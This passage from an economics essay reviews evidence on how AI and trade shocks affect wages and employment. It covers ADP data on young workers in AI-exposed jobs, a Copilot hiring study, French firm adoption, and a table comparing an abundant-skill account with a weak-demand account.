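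The last failure was in developing countries, which have many workers with little schooling. Freer trade should have raised those workers' relative pay, but Pinelopi Goldberg and Nina Pavcnik (2007) reviewed the evidence for countries that opened to trade in the 1980s and 1990s and found that skill premiums had mostly risen. Mexico had one of the largest increases.

Part of the explanation is consistent with the Stolper-Samuelson theorem. Before opening up to trade, Mexico and Colombia had protected clothing and other goods made by low-skilled workers most heavily, so the prices of those goods fell the most when tariffs came down. Under the theorem, the workers who made them should lose. China was also entering world markets, and Mexico wasn't especially rich in low-skilled labor compared with China. Goldberg and Pavcnik found other causes too, including new technology that favored skilled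 workers and companies moving jobs to Mexico that were low-skilled by American standards but skilled by Mexican ones.

The evidence supports the link from prices to wages more strongly than the link from endowments to prices. Analysts can therefore draw fairly safe conclusions about who loses once they know that AI has made a service cheaper, but if they know only that AI is abundant, they have to guess which prices will fall.

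### Young workers in exposed jobs

For AI itself, most of the evidence concerns jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with, using monthly records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million American workers up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent after November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

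Experienced workers show no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6 percent. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than fired more of them. Base pay has hardly changed. Employment of young workers fell in jobs where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, but not in jobs where they mainly use it as an aid.

The pattern looks like an increase in skilled labor at entry level, but this is uncertain for three reasons. Some of the difference between the two groups of occupations predates ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, a discrepancy that *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces mainly to education, health care and public administration. Finally, when the paper compares occupations with similar shares of graduates, the shortfall in the most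 exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth shrinks from 18 points to 9 and is only marginally significant.

This last weakness is hard to interpret. If young graduates are having a bad few years for some other reason, their difficulties are being wrongly attributed to AI. But if AI acts as extra graduates, it should hurt graduate occupations especially, and controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured.

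*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence (2026)* uses a second dataset, the government's main household survey. It finds that employment of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen by roughly 12 percent (0.127 log points) relative to both older workers and less exposed jobs. Yet the number of young people in exposed jobs has barely changed, and a relative decline like this can come from growth in the other groups.

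### Why studies of firms disagree

Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, reached the opposite conclusion about jobs. They compared 232 French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that didn't. Employment and sales both grew by about 5 percent more in the adopting firms, and employment grew even in occupations that AI seemed likely to replace. The exception was firms that used AI for administrative work, where employment in those occupations fell slightly. Aghion has since told IESE, a business school, that a repeat of the study in Denmark also found a positive effect. Banque de France (2026) likewise reports that European manufacturing and service firms that use AI more expect to hire more.

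The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The French firms adopted AI before language models could write a usable report. Adopters were also larger, with 108 employees on average compared with 35 for the other firms, and had three times the share of engineers. They might have grown faster even without AI, and some of their growth may have come at their rivals' expense.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, use the timing of contract reviews to separate the effects of AI from differences between the firms that adopt it and those that don't. They study GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38 percent of American programmers. Large firms buy software through legal and security reviews, and these firms had scheduled their contract reviews with GitHub before Copilot existed. Firms whose reviews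 happened to come early were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot after a year, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

Among firms that adopted because of the timing, hiring of technical workers fell by 29 percent a year later, from about 55 a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent. Hiring of experienced ones didn't change, although the new senior hires had more experience and more advanced degrees. Layoffs didn't rise. The drop in hiring was less than 0.2 percent of the firms' workforce each quarter, so total employment hardly changed in the first year.

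The study also suggests why earlier ones disagreed. Eventual adopters were already hiring faster before Copilot arrived, so comparing them with other firms makes AI look good for jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, monthly hiring at firms that never adopted fell from 2.7 percent of staff to 1.8 percent. Raymond and Dillon estimate that this general weakness in hiring accounts for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. Comparing exposed occupations with others can make AI look responsible for the whole fall.

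They also checked whether firms shifted work to India and found no sign of it. If anything, hiring slowed more in India than at home, which supports Leigh's warning that cheap machine expertise threatens countries that export office work.

The evidence is still about one tool, in large firms, up to mid-2025. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market (2026)* measures a company's exposure to AI agents, which carry out whole tasks without step-by-step guidance, by how closely its share price follows weekly use of agents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1 percent less growth in job advertisements over the next six months. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, the difference was 4.7 percent. Once the study accounts for agents, general AI use makes no detectable difference. This fits the task model, in which AI that takes over a task displaces people,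 while AI that speeds them up may not. However, share prices are an indirect measure of exposure, and investors may bid up companies they already expect to cut staff.

### Pay, regions and missing office jobs

The reference economy predicts lower pay for skilled workers, but not lower employment. Base pay hasn't moved much in the ADP data, but it may not capture the losses of people who end up in lower-paying jobs. *Graduating into Disruption (2026)*, a Census Bureau working paper, follows new graduates by college major. Those with the most AI-exposed majors start out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them take jobs in lower-paying industries. A graduate who becomes a shop manager instead of an analyst earns less, even if pay in both jobs stays the same. Studies of Chinese import competition found much the same thing when displaced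 factory workers moved to other industries.

Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method used in studies of Chinese imports to AI between 2010 and 2021. She estimated each commuting zone's exposure from its mix of industries and used AI adoption in Europe to isolate worldwide progress in the technology. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, the share of people with jobs fell by an extra 0.98 percentage points and average pay by an extra 2.3 percent. The losses fell mainly on manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill workers. AI in those years, which included machine vision and driverless warehouse carts, didn't affect the labour market as an increase in the number of graduates would.

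Huang then built a model of trade between regions to estimate the national effect, which can have the opposite sign to the regional effect. If AI cuts costs by 27 percent, one more adopting firm in every thousand raises the national average wage by 0.99 percent. With smaller savings, the wage can fall by as much as 0.8 percent. This matches the task formula, in which workers gain only if AI is much cheaper than people. But the size of the effects is hard to believe, because output in the model rises by at least 2.3 percent for each additional adopting firm per thousand. By simple scaling, a five-percentage-point rise in adoption would more than double national output.

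The report that has attracted the most attention is *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements and careers, and a group called RAISE US. The report finds that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

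The 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million depends on the assumption that a fifteen-year trend would have continued. The report's researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible explanations. Their figure for entry-level advertisements is more informative. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it was almost unchanged.

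Labor's share of income can also be used to check the predictions. Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of American gross domestic income. This is lower than the 60 percent that the earlier models use, mainly because this measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work.

An abundant supply of AI should lower people's share of income. In the reference economy, that share drops from 100 percent to 75 percent when the 50 AI workers are added. But the American share has been drifting down since around 1970, long before today's AI, and rising profit margins would lower it too.

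### Abundant skill or weak demand?

Both explanations predict fewer jobs for young office workers, so distinguishing them requires data on prices and output. Firms sell more office work at lower prices when AI makes it abundant, but they sell less when customers cut back, and prices may fall then too.

| What to compare | If AI makes skilled work abundant | If demand for office work is weak | What the data show |
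|---|---|---|---|
| Output and prices of exposed services | Output up, prices down | Output down, prices flat or down | The studies above don't measure both |
| Firms that got AI early by chance, against others | Early adopters cut hiring more | All cut alike | Both: a general fall, and a 29% cut caused by adoption |
| The gap after interest rates peaked | Keeps widening | Narrows | Wider in June 2026 than a year before |
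| Young against experienced workers | Depends on whose tasks AI does | Young lose most, because hiring stops first | Young lose most |
| Relative pay of graduates | Falls | Falls | Flat since 2015, but exposed new graduates earn less |
| Labor's share of income | Falls | Usually rises, since profits shrink first | Drifting down since around 1970 |

The Copilot study is the strongest evidence that AI itself is reducing demand for some workers. It is the only study here whose design rules out most other explanations, but it covers only programming. In other occupations, the timing of the gap fits AI better than interest rates as the cause, though the education result could have other causes. The French Treasury (Direction générale du Trésor, 2026) judged in June that AI's effect on total employment was still relatively small.

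None of this yet shows that people who do unexposed work gain, which is the other half of the theory's prediction. The 4.4 million new jobs elsewhere show that employers want such workers, but they don't show that cheaper services are raising those workers' real pay.

A flat skill premium doesn't rule out an AI shock either. Suppose AI has added the equivalent of 5 percent more skilled workers. With Katz and Murphy's elasticity, the premium would fall by about 3.4 percent, which would be hard to notice in a series that the standard model already predicts badly. In the reference economy, payments for the same AI workers would make up about 2.4 percent of all income. An early shock may therefore appear in the accounts of the companies that sell AI before it affects graduates' pay noticeably.
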